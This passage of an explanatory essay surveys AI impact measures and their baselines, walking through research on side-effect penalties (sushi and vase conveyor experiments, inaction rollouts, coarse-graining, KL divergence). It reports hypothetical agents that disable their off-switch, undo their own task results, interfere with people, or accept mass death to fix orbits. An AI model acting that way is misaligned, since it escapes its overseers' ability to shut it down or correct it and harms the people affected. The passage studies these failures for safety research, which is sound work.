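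Converting the money into energy doesn't distinguish the fraud from an honest payment. At 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, $200,000 buys 2 million kilowatt-hours, or 7.2 × 10¹² J, but an honest payment of the same invoice would get the same figure, so the joules only restate the price. The total is also unchanged, because the fraudster can now buy the energy that the company no longer can. Tracing the consequences until somebody is physically harmed can fail too. If the company is rich or well insured, that might never happen, and the fraud would count as having no impact.

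A data leak is a harder case because it can lead to both kinds of loss. Suppose an agent at a clinic copies one gigabyte of patient records to a public website. The clinic still has its records. Landauer's bound for a gigabyte is about 2 × 10⁻¹¹ J, whether the file contains diagnoses or random digits. An employer who finds an applicant's diagnosis in the file may reject the applicant, and no step involves hazardous energy.

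Another record in the file might contain the new address of someone hiding from a violent former partner. If the partner goes there and attacks them, the reply is right that the attack involves hazardous energy. But to include that energy in the score, a designer would first have to predict who will read the file and what they will do. That prediction takes most of the effort, and once the designer has concluded that the leak could lead to an attack, calculating the attack's energy adds little.

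Part of the disagreement is about what counts as an accident. Gibson claimed that only an exchange of energy can injure a living organism, and neither the fraud nor the rejected job application refutes that. *Engineering a Safer World* defines accidents more broadly, to include major losses of equipment, money and information as well as deaths and injuries. A general measure of impact needs a similarly broad scope, because otherwise most of what a software agent does would score zero.

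### Decision-energy density

Some writers keep the word "energy" and change what it refers to. Shu and Wei (2026), in *AI Safety as Control of Irreversibility*, a theoretical preprint, define the "decision-energy density" of a person, institution or AI system as

E = λ × ι × ρ

Here λ is the rate at which the system makes decisions, ι is the average size of their impact, and ρ is their reach, meaning how many processes, targets or contexts each decision affects. The definition reflects a difference between software and heavy machinery. An AI system can easily repeat its decisions and carry them out in many places, so it can have a large effect without any single decision being remarkable.

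An operator can count λ and ρ from logs. Suppose two agents each send 10 emails an hour, and 3 people act on each email. One agent sends meeting reminders and the other sends decisions on contracts.

| Agent | λ (per hour) | ρ | ι (assumed) | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meeting reminders | 10 | 3 | 0.1 | 3 |
| Contract decisions | 10 | 3 | 1,000 | 30,000 |

The second agent scores 10,000 times as high, and the entire difference comes from the assumed values of ι. Shu and Wei give no unit for ι and no procedure for finding it. For a single decision that affects one target, with λ and ρ both equal to 1, the formula reduces to E = ι, so the impact it calculates is the impact that was assumed.

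The same gap affects the comparison that motivates the definition, between a system that makes one high-impact decision a week and a system that triggers thousands of medium-impact actions a minute. At 1,000 a minute, the faster system takes about 10 million actions a week. With equal reach, it scores higher unless the weekly decision has more than 10 million times the impact of the faster system's average action. An impact measure should determine whether it does.

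Averaging also hides disasters. A thousand emails with an impact of 1 each have the same average impact as 999 emails with no impact and one with an impact of 1,000. A supervisor would want to treat those two batches very differently.

Shu and Wei anticipate the complaint that their "energy" is only a metaphor. They answer that they don't claim it is a conserved physical quantity, and compare it to economic concepts such as market power, which are useful without a physical basis. The comparison is reasonable up to a point, but economists can estimate market power from data on prices and costs, and nothing similar is available for ι. Shu and Wei say the framework's most important limitation is empirical, and that researchers still need to calibrate it for particular sectors.

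The rate of decisions is useful even without ι. Shu and Wei point out that small risks accumulate. If each email independently has a 1 in 1,000 chance of contributing to an irreversible loss, then 1,000 emails have a 63% chance of contributing to at least one. This calculation needs only a definition of irreversible loss and an estimate of how often emails contribute to one.

Their proposed safeguards don't use the decision-energy score either. They would deny AI systems any authority over decisions that are very hard to reverse, keep critical resources such as "high-trust communication channels" out of their direct control, and limit how fast they can expand their own powers. For action C, the second safeguard would mean restricting access to the email account that suppliers trust, rather than scoring each message sent from it. Someone would still have to judge which channels are critical.

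### Limiting how steeply effects grow

A much more informal idea, which its author posted online as half-baked, is to measure how quickly an action's effects grow as the agent does more of it. The author gives the example of a board fixed to a wall at one end, where doubling the width makes the board twice as stiff but doubling the thickness makes it eight times as stiff. If an effect is proportional to xⁿ, doubling x multiplies the effect by 2ⁿ, so the scaling exponent n is 1 for width and 3 for thickness. A designer might forbid actions whose exponents exceed some limit.

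An exponent is an attractive measure because it depends only on the ratio between two effects, so the unit of impact cancels out. It would also detect some dangerous messages. If one person sends a chain letter to r people, and every recipient forwards it to r new people, r⁵ people receive it in the fifth round. The exponent is 5, so doubling r multiplies the number of recipients in that round by 32.

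The author warned that the agent would have to estimate the exponents honestly, that the idea needs a much more rigorous definition, and that it is probably not that useful, but thought it might suit an AI that already intends to accept human correction and only needs some common sense about which experiments to try.

Using the exponent also causes problems in simple cases. Kinetic energy has an exponent of 2 in speed, so a limit of 1 would forbid the warehouse robot from moving at all, even at a speed that couldn't hurt anyone. Doubling a quantity doesn't turn "Contract approved" into "Contract rejected", so that difference has no exponent. Pressing the kettle's switch twice as hard changes nothing, so its exponent is zero, but so is the exponent for a switch that launches a missile.

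## What should the world after an action be compared with?

Collisions have a natural baseline, a robot at rest, but impact in general does not. Suppose an agent deletes a customer folder on Monday that the company's own clean-up script would have deleted on Friday. On Saturday, the folder is gone compared with the previous Sunday, but nothing is different from how it would have been without the agent. Both comparisons are accurate, so whoever builds an impact measure has to choose a baseline.

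Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, compared three:

- The *starting state* is the world as it was when the agent began.
- The *inaction* baseline is the world as it would be now if the agent had done nothing since it began.
- The *stepwise inaction* baseline is the world as it would be now if the agent had done everything it did up to the last step, and then taken the null action instead of its latest action.

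For an agent that has run for an hour, the three states to compare against are the world as it was an hour ago, the world as it would be now if the agent had done nothing for the whole hour, and the world as it would be now if the agent had acted as it did until the last moment and then done nothing.

Armstrong and Levinstein use an older form of the inaction baseline, the world in which the AI never turned on. To make that world a real possibility, they suggest sending the switch-on signal along a wire that passes through an unstable gas, which has a tiny chance of blocking the signal. The AI then compares what it expects if the signal got through with what it expects if it did not.

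Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019) introduced the stepwise baseline in *Conservative Agency*. They point out that each baseline makes a different assumption about why the world suits people. The starting state assumes the world is already well arranged. The inaction baseline assumes processes already under way will arrange it well, and the stepwise baseline assumes those processes, including other people, keep adjusting to what the agent does.

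### Interference with other people's changes

Comparing the world with its starting state works well as long as only the agent changes anything. If there is a clock in the room, its hands move away from their starting positions, and a measure that counts this movement as impact gives the agent a reason to stop the clock.

Krakovna and her co-authors tested for this with a simulated sushi restaurant on a small grid of squares. A conveyor belt carries a dish towards a hungry customer, who eats it if it reaches the end. The agent gets 50 points for reaching a goal square elsewhere, and one of the two equally short routes there knocks the sushi off the belt. The researchers scored the agent's behaviour from 0 (it takes the sushi) to 1 (it leaves the sushi alone).

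An agent with no impact penalty scored 0.8. With the starting state as the baseline, agents scored 0 under two of the three deviation measures, including relative reachability, which counts how much harder it has become to reach other states. Once the sushi is eaten, no state in which it still exists can be reached, so the penalty led these agents to stop the customer from eating it. The third measure checked only whether the agent could get back to the starting state. It avoided the problem by accident, because nothing could restore that state and the penalty was therefore the same whatever the agent did. Under both inaction baselines, agents scored close to 1, because the customer also eats the sushi when the agent does nothing.

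*Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2020) later turned the example into a definition. A measure creates an *interference incentive* if the agent could still score better by departing from the default course of action when the reward for the task is set to zero. An agent that earns nothing for any task should do best by doing nothing. The researchers tested a reward for keeping possible future tasks achievable. The agent interfered with the sushi once per episode (one run of the simulation) without a baseline, and never with an inaction baseline. When a neural network estimated the reward, the agent interfered 0.64 times per episode without the baseline and 0.05 times with it.

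They proved that their method removes the incentive only when chance plays no part. Krakovna illustrated the difficulty on AXRP with an example in which a person has a 10% chance of coming in and eating the sushi. If the person comes, the agent should let them eat it, and if not, the agent should leave the sushi intact. Comparing the outcome with an average over both possibilities would be wrong in either case. In a simulation, the designer can avoid this by rerunning the default course with the same random numbers, but the real world has no such numbers to reuse.

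### The vase on the conveyor belt

The inaction baseline has a different fault, which Krakovna and her co-authors showed with a second conveyor belt example. The belt carries a vase that breaks if it reaches the end. The agent gets 50 points for taking the vase off, there is no penalty for moving, and the episode lasts 20 steps. The designer wants the agent to take the vase off and leave it off.

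A simplified deviation measure can show what each baseline rewards. It depends only on whether the vase is whole, and the agent loses one point for each step at which the real vase and the baseline vase differ. Suppose that the vase breaks at step 5 if nobody touches it, and that the agent can take it off at step 1.

Under the inaction baseline, the agent collects its 50 points at step 1. From step 5 onwards, the vase is broken in the world where the agent did nothing, but the real vase is whole. The agent loses a point for that difference at each of the remaining 16 steps and ends with 34. If it instead puts the vase back on the belt, and the vase breaks at step 8, the two worlds differ only at steps 5, 6 and 7. The agent then ends with 47 points and a broken vase. This is *offsetting*, in which the agent undoes the result of its own task to get back to the baseline.

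| Baseline | Leave vase on belt | Take it off | Take it off, then put it back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting state | −16 | 50 | 37 |
| Inaction | 0 | 34 | 47 |
| Stepwise inaction | 0 | 50 | 50 |
| Stepwise inaction with rollouts | 0 | 49 | 48 |

The agents in the experiment mostly matched the predictions in this table. With the starting state baseline, or with stepwise inaction and rollouts (explained below), they took the vase off and left it off under every deviation measure. With the inaction baseline, the agent put the vase back under every measure that penalized changes in either direction and under some that penalized only losses. The agent with no penalty scored 0.98, so here too the wrong baseline was worse than no impact measure.

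Poor tuning does not explain these failures. For each penalty, Krakovna and colleagues tried eight weights between 0.1 and 300 and kept the one that gave the best behaviour by the designer's true standard, which the agent could not see. No positive weight would have helped in the simplified example, because the agent has already collected its 50 points and loses nothing by putting the vase back. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026), which builds on the method from *Conservative Agency*, replaces the fixed weight with one that adjusts as the agent runs, which guarantees limits on how often violations occur. Adjusting the weight does not fix a baseline in which the vase is broken.

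Some measures avoided offsetting under the inaction baseline by penalizing only losses that the agent could never reverse. Taking a vase off a belt is reversible, so they did not penalize the rescue, and the agent had nothing to offset. But they also did not penalize any other disruption that somebody could eventually reverse.

### Delayed effects and inaction rollouts

In the table, plain stepwise inaction gives 50 points whether or not the agent puts the vase back. The vase is still whole when it returns to the belt, so the measure registers no difference. When the vase breaks a few steps later, it would have broken even if the agent had done nothing at that step, so the measure again registers no difference. An agent that drops a vase from a tall building is not penalized for the same reason.

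The usual fix is an *inaction rollout*, a simulation of what happens if the agent does nothing from some point on. The agent runs one from the state after its action and another from the state after the null action, then compares the two futures. If it puts the vase back, the vase breaks in the first future and survives in the second, so the measure penalizes the breakage immediately. In the table's last row, the agent loses one point for rescuing the vase, because that changes whether it breaks, and would lose another for reversing that change.

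In an example from *Conservative Agency*, an agent will shut down unless it disables its off-switch within its first two steps. Suppose the measure tracks how well the agent could pursue the goal of staying on, which earns one point per step, with each later step worth 0.996 times the one before. Staying on forever is then worth 250. If the measure compares disabling the switch now with pausing for one step, the difference is only 1, because after the pause the agent could still disable the switch and collect 249. With rollouts, the measure compares a future in which the agent stays on with one in which it shuts down, so the penalty is large. In the paper's experiments, an agent without rollouts disabled the switch.

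Rollouts need a model accurate enough to simulate the world, and the 2018 experiments gave the agents a perfect one. Someone must also decide how far ahead to look. Turner and colleagues compared the two futures at a single later step, which misses anything that happens afterwards. Krakovna and her co-authors averaged the comparison over all later steps, giving less weight to distant ones. If each step counts 0.99 times as much as the one before, a permanent change that begins after 100 steps counts 37% as much as an immediate one, but a change that begins after 1,000 steps counts only 0.004% as much.

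Rollouts can also be misleading for actions that make sense only as part of a sequence. In *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021) give the example of an agent considering a jump. In the rollout, the agent does nothing after taking off, so the simulation leaves out the landing it would have prepared. They suggest simulating the agent's actual plan instead.

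### When the agent should undo its effects

The 2018 paper favours stepwise inaction because it removes offsetting. The 2020 paper instead recommends inaction from the beginning, because of a case in which the agent should offset.

An agent must open its front door to go to the shop. If the door stays open, the wind will knock over and break a vase inside. With stepwise inaction and rollouts, the agent is penalized for the broken vase as soon as it opens the door, because the rollout assumes that it then does nothing and the door stays open. After that, the baseline includes the broken vase, so closing the door does not cancel the penalty, and a measure that penalizes changes in either direction penalizes the agent again. The inaction baseline instead uses the world where the agent stayed at home and the vase is intact, so the agent has a reason to close the door.

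The agent takes the vase off the belt to keep it intact, whereas it opens the door only to get to the shop. Neither inaction baseline distinguishes these cases, because the stepwise version discourages undoing either action and the other version encourages undoing both.

Krakovna blamed the reward for the agent's behavior in the belt case. If the agent earned points for every step at which the vase was intact, it would keep the vase intact. In the simplified example, any reward above one point per step is enough. Lindner and colleagues list three problems with this approach. A reward large enough to stop offsetting may also lead the agent to accept new side effects to keep collecting the reward. Many tasks have no single finished state to reward. An agent that keeps earning points after finishing its task has a reason to avoid being switched off.

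Under the inaction baseline, the designer also has to list everything good that should follow from a task. For example, an agent that cures a patient's cancer has less impact if the patient still dies when the cancer would have killed them. To prevent this, the designer would have to reward the patient's survival and whatever the patient does with the extra years. Krakovna told AXRP that she wasn't sure this was feasible.

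Other repairs try to separate the two kinds of undoing. The agent could reset its baseline after each completed sub-task, an approach Krakovna called ad hoc. Naiff and Goel consider comparing whole plans over a short window. The agent would then close the door before it left, but it would have no reason to reverse something it did years ago, after people had built on it. Both problems return in a milder form, because the agent can still offset effects within the window and the comparison misses effects beyond it.

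Lindner and colleagues propose using a causal graph to decide which effects the agent may undo. The agent would not be allowed to undo anything that the finished task causes, such as the intact vase, but could undo anything else, such as the draught from the door. This rule needs a reliable causal graph and a clear finishing point, and it would still get some cases wrong. On AXRP, Krakovna and the host, Daniel Filan, discussed an agent that sets up a nuclear power plant, which then pollutes. The pollution is an effect of the finished task, so the rule would forbid the agent from cleaning it up.

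### When doing nothing has effects of its own

Both inaction baselines depend on a null action, and for some agents that action is dangerous. If an agent driving a car into a bend does nothing, the car leaves the road. The 2018 paper notes that a stepwise measure would not penalize this agent for spilling coffee in the car, because the crash in the baseline would have spilled it anyway. Lindner and colleagues point out that inaction from the beginning can also fail if the agent took over from a human driver while the car was already moving.

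A designer could replace the null action with a better default, such as following the road for a self-driving car. But an expert has to write that default and show that it is safe, and an agent that manages email would need a different one.

Researchers disagree about whether the baseline should be safe. Lindner and colleagues say that it should represent a safe policy. Krakovna and colleagues (2020) say that it should represent what happens without the agent's intervention, even if that outcome is bad, because the agent did not cause it. This is reasonable for the sushi, which the customer would have eaten anyway, but much less convincing when the agent is driving a car, because everyone else in the car is relying on it to steer.

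People rely on replies in the same way. Suppose a supplier writes to a company, "We will start production on Friday unless you object." The company's email agent knows nobody has approved the contract. If it sends nothing, production starts, just as it does in the baseline, so its silence scores zero on both inaction measures. Replying "Please wait" prevents production from starting and scores high. If the penalty for impact were large enough, the agent would therefore stay silent.

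Silence can be as informative as a message. Suppose the supplier was 50% sure of the approval and, as in the earlier example, needs to be 80% sure to start. It knows that customers who object reply nine times out of ten, and that customers who approve never reply. Silence is ten times as likely from a customer who approves as from one who objects, so it raises the supplier's belief to 91%, which is enough to start.

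Comparing with the starting state would count the production as a change, but it would also count production that the company wanted. A more precise fix is to define the null action as an automatic reply such as "No decision yet, please hold," so that silence counts as a departure from the default. But someone would have to write a suitable default for each kind of message, and a holding reply also has effects, since it delays the supplier.

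Even leaving an AI switched off can provoke a response. Armstrong and Levinstein note that if the switch-on signal failed, the designers would probably try again. A world "without the AI" may therefore be one where it starts a few minutes later.

### Agents that back each other up

Comparing an action with inaction can also miss an agent's impact when another agent would have done the same thing, as Stuart Armstrong noticed. Suppose two agents have orders to delete the only copy of a customer folder, one at midnight and the other at five past in case the first fails. The first agent has almost no impact by this measure, because the second would have deleted the folder anyway. The second has none because the folder is already gone, so the measure misses the loss they caused together.

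Armstrong and Levinstein suggest making each AI indifferent to whether the others exist. If each agent assumes that the other is absent, it calculates that its own action destroys the folder, which solves the problem.

The same assumption hides impact when agents complement each other. Armstrong and Levinstein use this deliberately to get a large useful effect from two low-impact AIs. In their example, a laser could deflect an approaching asteroid. One AI, Alice, supplies the horizontal coordinate for aiming the laser, and another, Bob, supplies the vertical one. Each assumes that the other is off, in which case the laser would miss and the AI's own output would change almost nothing. Both are actually on, so the laser hits. The arrangement breaks down if either AI can see that the other is on, because it must then act on an assumption that contradicts what it observes.

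A harmful pair could pass the same test. Suppose one agent emails a thief an account number and another emails the PIN. If a harmful result counts as 1, each agent gets the following score:

| What each agent assumes about the other | Either one can delete the folder | The thief needs both emails |
|---|---|---|
| It acts as it really would | 0 | 1 |
| It is absent | 1 | 0 |

A designer could instead compare the world with one in which neither agent acted, which gives the pair a score of 1 in both cases. The designer then has to decide which agents to group together, and ten agents form 1,023 possible groups. The designer also has to limit what a group includes. If it includes the company's own clean-up script, the measure counts a folder's deletion as part of the agents' impact, even though the script would have deleted the folder by Friday.

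## Can impact be measured as the amount of difference an action makes to the world?

After choosing a baseline, a designer still has to decide how to measure the actual world's distance from it. The most literal way is to treat that distance as a physical quantity, regardless of whether anyone minds the change. The designer could count everything the action affects, or add up how far it moves every atom. Either method would put a collision, a deleted folder and an email on the same scale. In *Low impact*, an article on the AI alignment website Arbital, the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky explains why neither method works.

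### Counting what an action affects

Suppose R is the number of variables in the world that change because the agent acted. Every action has some effect on everything in its future light cone, the region of space and time that a signal from the action could reach. Twitching a thumb moves atoms, and their gravity eventually pulls very slightly on atoms across the galaxy. R is therefore at its maximum for every action.

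If every action gets the same penalty and standing still gets none, the penalty affects whether the robot acts but not which action it prefers. In the example of the robot and the vase, the direct path earned 6 points, the detour earned 4 and standing still earned 0. Subtracting the same penalty from both paths leaves the direct path 2 points ahead of the detour. The robot therefore breaks the vase when the penalty is below 6 and stands still when it is above 6, and it never takes the detour.

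This fault might not show up in testing. A simple agent may have a world model in which pushing a box affects only the box, so the penalty seems to work. When the agent learns enough physics to see that everything is connected, all its actions have the maximum measured impact, and the penalty no longer affects its choices. Arbital warns that by then the agent may be too intelligent for anyone to shut down.

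### Adding up the movement of atoms

The designer could instead measure how far things move:

R = E‖(o | π₀) − (o | πₖ)‖

Here π₀ is the policy of doing nothing, πₖ is the agent's plan, o is the outcome, and the double bars stand for the distance between the two outcomes. E means the average over everything that might happen. A distant atom that moves by a trillionth of a millimetre now adds almost nothing to the measured impact.

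The table gives rough scores for five events. It weights each atom by its mass, so that the unit is the kilogram-metre.

| Event | Mass moved | Average distance | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A vase breaks and the pieces scatter | 1 kg | 0.5 m | 0.5 |
| Somebody carries the vase to another table | 1 kg | 5 m | 5 |
| Somebody opens a window and the air in the room changes | 60 kg | 3 m | 180 |
| Everybody on Earth dies and the bodies end up scattered around the planet | 4 × 10¹¹ kg | 10⁷ m | 4 × 10¹⁸ |
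| The Earth shifts by a thousandth of a millimetre | 6 × 10²⁴ kg | 10⁻⁶ m | 6 × 10¹⁸ |

If impact is measured as the amount of difference an action makes to the world, moving a vase safely scores ten times as much as breaking it. Deleting the only copy of a customer folder scores far less than opening a window, because it changes only some electric charge or magnetism on a disk.

The last two rows are a version of a thought experiment by Stuart Armstrong, which Naiff and Goel repeat. An AI realises that it has slightly unbalanced the Earth and that within a billion years the planets will be well away from where they would have been. Killing everyone would be a trivial change compared with displacing that much mass, so the AI might accept everyone's death in order to correct the orbits. Astronomers can't reliably forecast orbits that far ahead, but the argument depends only on the tiny shift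 in the table.

Naiff and Goel use the example to argue that it doesn't help to describe the world by its large objects, such as animals and mountains, instead of its atoms, because planets are large objects too.

Chaotic systems, such as the weather, cause a different problem because they amplify tiny disturbances. Suppose a robot moves some air by a thousandth of a millimetre, and the difference this makes to the weather doubles every two days. After 40 doublings, or 80 days, air is about 1,000 km from where it would otherwise have been. From then on, the difference can't grow much, because the weather with the robot's action is unrelated to the weather without it.

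The atmosphere has a mass of about 5 × 10¹⁸ kg. If the robot's small movement eventually changes the weather so much that the average air molecule is 10,000 km from where it would have been, the movement scores 5 × 10²⁵, about ten million times the score for killing everyone. The penalty again reaches its maximum, even though it now measures how far things move.

An agent that has already changed the weather as much as possible incurs no extra penalty for choosing how the weather changes, so according to Arbital, it might as well cause a hurricane on purpose. If the agent expects the same penalty in future tasks, it also has a reason to take control of the weather now, so that its later actions don't disturb the weather.

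A score based on atoms also depends on a theory of physics. If the agent concludes that there are really only quarks, a rule about atoms may apply to nothing and return zero. If the agent adopts quantum mechanics, in which a complete description of the world covers every possible arrangement of its particles, every action may get the maximum score. The designer would need a distance that gives sensible answers under any theory the agent might come to believe. Even if such a distance exists, as Arbital supposes for the sake of argument, the problem with the weather remains.

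### Describing the world by billions of features

Armstrong and Levinstein accept that every act changes the whole physical world, and look for a description that leaves out changes that don't matter, such as the US president's atoms being slightly to the left of where they would have been. They use *coarse-graining*, which treats two worlds as the same if they agree on a chosen list of features. Their examples include the air pressure in Dhaka, the average brightness of the night at the South Pole, the rotation speed of Jupiter's moon Io, and the closing numbers of the Shanghai stock exchange. They think a superintelligent AI would require millions or billions of such features.

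Let V be one complete set of values for all the features, and let X be the event that the AI's switch-on signal gets through. Then

R = max |P(V | X) − P(V | not X)|

The AI estimates how likely each complete set of values is if the AI is on and if it is off. R is the largest gap between the two estimates for any set.

Most of the features are there to detect large impacts. An AI that seized the world's industry to filter spam would almost certainly change some of them. With n yes-or-no features, the world has 2ⁿ possible descriptions, so 300 features give more descriptions than there are particles in the visible universe. Armstrong and Levinstein hope that each added feature makes it harder for the AI to find a harmful plan that leaves all of them unchanged. They admit that an AI powerful enough to control the world could set the features to any values it chose, so the penalty has to stop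 it before it gains that much power.

The AI only has to estimate the features, so nobody has to measure them. The definitions can also be crude. For example, the closing numbers of the stock exchange could be defined as the signal on a particular wire, whatever that signal turns out to mean. This partly answers the objection about physics, since the wire carries the same signal whether the AI believes in atoms or quarks. However, the designer has to leave out any feature that follows directly from the AI being on, such as its own electricity use.

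Naiff and Goel add that a feature can be useful even if nobody cares about it. People may not value the Moon for itself, but its disappearance would affect many things they do value. They also note that the measure still works if the agent gets a second program to act for it. A deleted folder affects the measure in the same way whichever program deleted it.

### An example with three features

Suppose the features are whether the customer folder exists on Friday, whether the supplier has started production, and whether it is raining in Dhaka. If the agent is off, the folder certainly exists, and the other two features each have an independent 50% chance of being true. Action C is to send the email "Contract approved", which raises the chance of production to 95%.

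| Folder | Production | Rain in Dhaka | Agent off | Agent on | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exists | Started | Yes | 0.25 | 0.475 | 0.225 |
| Exists | Started | No | 0.25 | 0.475 | 0.225 |
| Exists | Not started | Yes | 0.25 | 0.025 | 0.225 |
| Exists | Not started | No | 0.25 | 0.025 | 0.225 |
| Gone | Any | Any | 0 | 0 | 0 |

For action C, R is 0.225. For action B, each of the four descriptions in which the folder exists falls from 0.25 to 0, and each of the four in which it is gone rises from 0 to 0.25, so R is 0.25. R therefore puts the deletion and the email on one scale. Action A, the robot's collision, scores 0 because none of the three features describes the robot or what it hits.

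The rain is unrelated to the email, but it affects the score. Without that feature there would be four possible descriptions, and action C would score 0.45. Every unrelated feature that behaves like a coin toss halves the score, because it splits each description into two that are half as likely. With 30 more such features, the email scores about 2 × 10⁻¹⁰. Under this formula, an agent gets a high score only if it makes one very detailed description of the world likely, for example by controlling the weather in 30 cities. The formula might be enough to detect an AI that is taking over the world, but designers who chose different numbers of features can't use it to compare their scores.

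Armstrong and Levinstein offer the formula as one possibility and say softer versions might also work. One would add up all the increases in probability instead of taking the largest. Action C then scores 0.45 and action B scores 1, with or without the rain. But when there are many features, tiny changes to each can bring this total close to its maximum of 1. If an action changes the chance of each of ten million independent features from 50% to 50.1%, the total is about 0.998, almost the same as for an action that is certain to destroy the folder.

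A designer could also look at one feature at a time and take the largest change in any single probability. This avoids both problems but can miss changes in how features are correlated. Suppose a company keeps two copies of a folder, and each has an independent 10% chance of being lost, so the chance of losing both is 1%. An agent moves the copies onto one disk, which has a 10% chance of failing. Each copy still has a 10% chance of being lost, so this measure scores the move 0, even though the chance of losing both copies has risen from 1% to 10%. The original formula gives the move a score of 0.09.

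The designer must also decide how to add up distances over time. If the penalty applies to the difference at every step, an agent that moves a box out of its way for ten steps and then puts it back is penalized ten times. Naiff and Goel describe a penalty by Charlie Griffin and colleagues that instead applies to the change in distance since the previous step. Moving the box adds a point to the penalty and returning it subtracts that point, apart from a small adjustment for time, so only the final state counts. This works well for the box, but an agent could also take the customer folder offline for a year and receive almost no penalty as long as it restored the folder at the end.

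### Choosing and binning the features

*Safe impact measure* (Yudkowsky, 2015) sets two conditions for an impact measure. The measure must capture every change to anything a person might care about, and it must not raise so many false alarms that no plan counts as low-impact. Tracking more features of the world helps meet the first condition but makes the second harder to meet. For example, if the measure tracked whether the office printer is warm, printing a page would count as an impact.

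Features that take a continuous range of values, such as air pressure or money, need dividing into bins, and Armstrong and Levinstein say only that the binning should be sensible. The choice can decide the answer. Suppose an agent expects a company's bank balance on Friday to be somewhere between $1 million and $2 million, with every amount equally likely. It then pays a fraudulent invoice for $200,000, which moves the range to between $0.8 million and $1.8 million. If the balance is the only feature, R is as follows:

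| Width of each bin, starting from $0 | R for the fraud |
|---|---|
| $5 million | 0 |
| $1 million | 0.2 |
| $100,000 | 0.1 |
| $1 | 0.000001 |

With the widest bins, the balance falls in the first bin whether or not the fraud happens. With the narrowest bins, each balance is so unlikely that no single probability can change by much.

If the agent knows the balance exactly, the score is 0 when the balance stays in the same bin and 1 when it moves to a different bin, no matter how far away. With bins of $1 million, a fall from $1.9 million to $1.7 million scores 0, while a one-cent payment that takes the balance from $1 million to $999,999.99 scores 1. With bins of one dollar, losing $10 and losing $200,000 both score 1.

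A designer could fix this by measuring the distance in dollars. To find which change is largest, the designer would then need a rate for converting between dollars, millimetres of rain and customer folders, and neither physics nor statistics provides one.

### How much it matters that the AI is on

Armstrong and Levinstein also suggest a measure based on information. If an AI has a large impact, then knowing that it is on should tell you much more about the future than an ordinary fact does. Their formula is

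R = max |E(u′ | S, X) − E(u′ | S, not X)|

u′ is a utility function, which scores possible futures, and S is a set of facts about the world. The maximum runs over a large collection of utility functions and all combinations of facts from a long list. The AI has a low impact if knowing that it is on barely changes the expected value of any of these functions, whichever of the listed facts one also knows.

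Suppose one function is the number of parts the supplier makes, which is 100 if production starts and 0 if it does not. The email "Contract approved" raises the expected number from 50 to 95, so R is at least 45. If the function counts parts in dozens, the same increase is only 3.75. A utility function has no natural unit, so the designer must put all the functions on a common scale. The choice of scale determines how many parts count as much as one customer folder.

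Including other facts in S helps measure the impact of messages that are harmful only in combination, like the account number and the PIN. Suppose the account holds $10,000, and an agent emails the PIN to a thief who has a 1 in 1,000 chance of already knowing the number. The expected loss is $10. But if S includes the fact that the thief knows the number, the loss is $10,000, and taking the maximum selects this case.

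The same maximum can make a harmless email look dangerous. Armstrong and Levinstein require only that the facts be compatible with the AI being on and with it being off. One such fact could be that the supplier will burn down its factory if it receives any email from the company. If the list includes that fact, every email to the supplier gets a score equal to the factory's value. The designer would have to exclude facts below some threshold of probability, and the choice of threshold would affect the score.

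### How easily an observer could detect the AI

Armstrong and Levinstein's next idea is that an AI has a low impact if an observer in, say, 50 years could not tell whether it was ever on. They compare this to someone who may have lived in London in the 19th century. If nobody today could tell whether that person existed, the person probably had very little impact.

A perfect observer with all the evidence might always be able to tell, so Armstrong and Levinstein ask how much evidence the observer needs. They imagine giving the observer a growing random sample of data about the future world until the evidence favours one answer by more than ten to one. R is the share of all the data the observer has seen by then.

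Suppose the future contains a million records. If an AI has transformed the world, each record might be 1.1 times as likely with the AI on as with it off. These ratios multiply across independent records, and 1.1²⁵ is about 10.8, so the observer needs only 25 records and R is 0.000025. If the AI has done very little, each record might be only 1.0001 times as likely, so the observer needs about 23,000 records and R is 0.023.

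The formula therefore works backwards as a penalty, because R is larger for the AI that did less. Subtracting R from the reward would encourage the AI to leave as many traces as possible. Using 1/R instead corrects the order, giving 40,000 for the first AI and about 43 for the second, but 1/R has no upper limit as R approaches zero. Arbital warns against penalties of this kind, because an agent might spend all its effort making enormous penalties even less likely when they were already almost impossible. Using 1 − R avoids this problem but barely distinguishes the two AIs, giving 0.999975 and 0.977.

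Detectability also differs from impact. An AI that engraves its serial number on a rock on the Moon is easy to detect but harms nobody. A poisoning does serious harm but may be undetectable 50 years later, when the victims and everyone who knew them are dead. Checking the world only at one later date can therefore miss harm that happened in between.

### Kullback-Leibler divergence

The last of Armstrong and Levinstein's proposals compares the two probability distributions over future worlds as a whole. Without a powerful AI, probability is spread widely over many possible futures. An AI optimising for one goal makes a few outcomes very likely, which changes the shape of the distribution. A designer could compare the distributions' averages, spreads or peaks. Armstrong and Levinstein warn that an AI might keep the shape similar and still bring about exactly the world it is optimising for.

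The standard way to compare two distributions is the *Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence*:

D(P‖Q) = Σ P log₂(P/Q)

The sum runs over all possible outcomes. The result, in bits, is the average strength of the evidence for P over Q that an observer gets from seeing an outcome when P is true. For the email, production has a 95% chance under P and 50% under Q, so

D = 0.95 × log₂(0.95/0.5) + 0.05 × log₂(0.05/0.5) ≈ 0.71 bits

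The divergence is infinite when it is calculated over complete descriptions of the world. A complete description includes whether the switch-on signal got through. If the signal failed, every world in which the AI is on has a probability of zero, so the formula divides by zero. The divergence is therefore infinite whether the AI then takes over the planet or does nothing. The measure saturated in the same way when the agent counted every variable it affected.

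Leaving the signal out of the description makes the divergence finite in some cases, such as the email, but it remains infinite whenever the AI brings about something that would otherwise have been impossible. If a folder would certainly have survived, deleting it scores infinity. If it had a 99.9% chance of surviving, deleting it scores about 10 bits, and at 99.9999% it scores about 20. The score measures how sure the agent was that the folder would have survived, whether the folder holds customer records or old screenshots.

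Armstrong and Levinstein suggest using a divergence with an upper limit, but say it remains to be seen whether this works. One candidate is the sum of the squared changes in probability. On that measure, changing the chance of production from 50% to 95% scores 0.405, and deleting a folder that would certainly have survived scores 2, the maximum. Deleting a folder no longer scores infinity, but deleting the screenshots still scores as much as deleting the customer records.

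### Why bits don't measure importance

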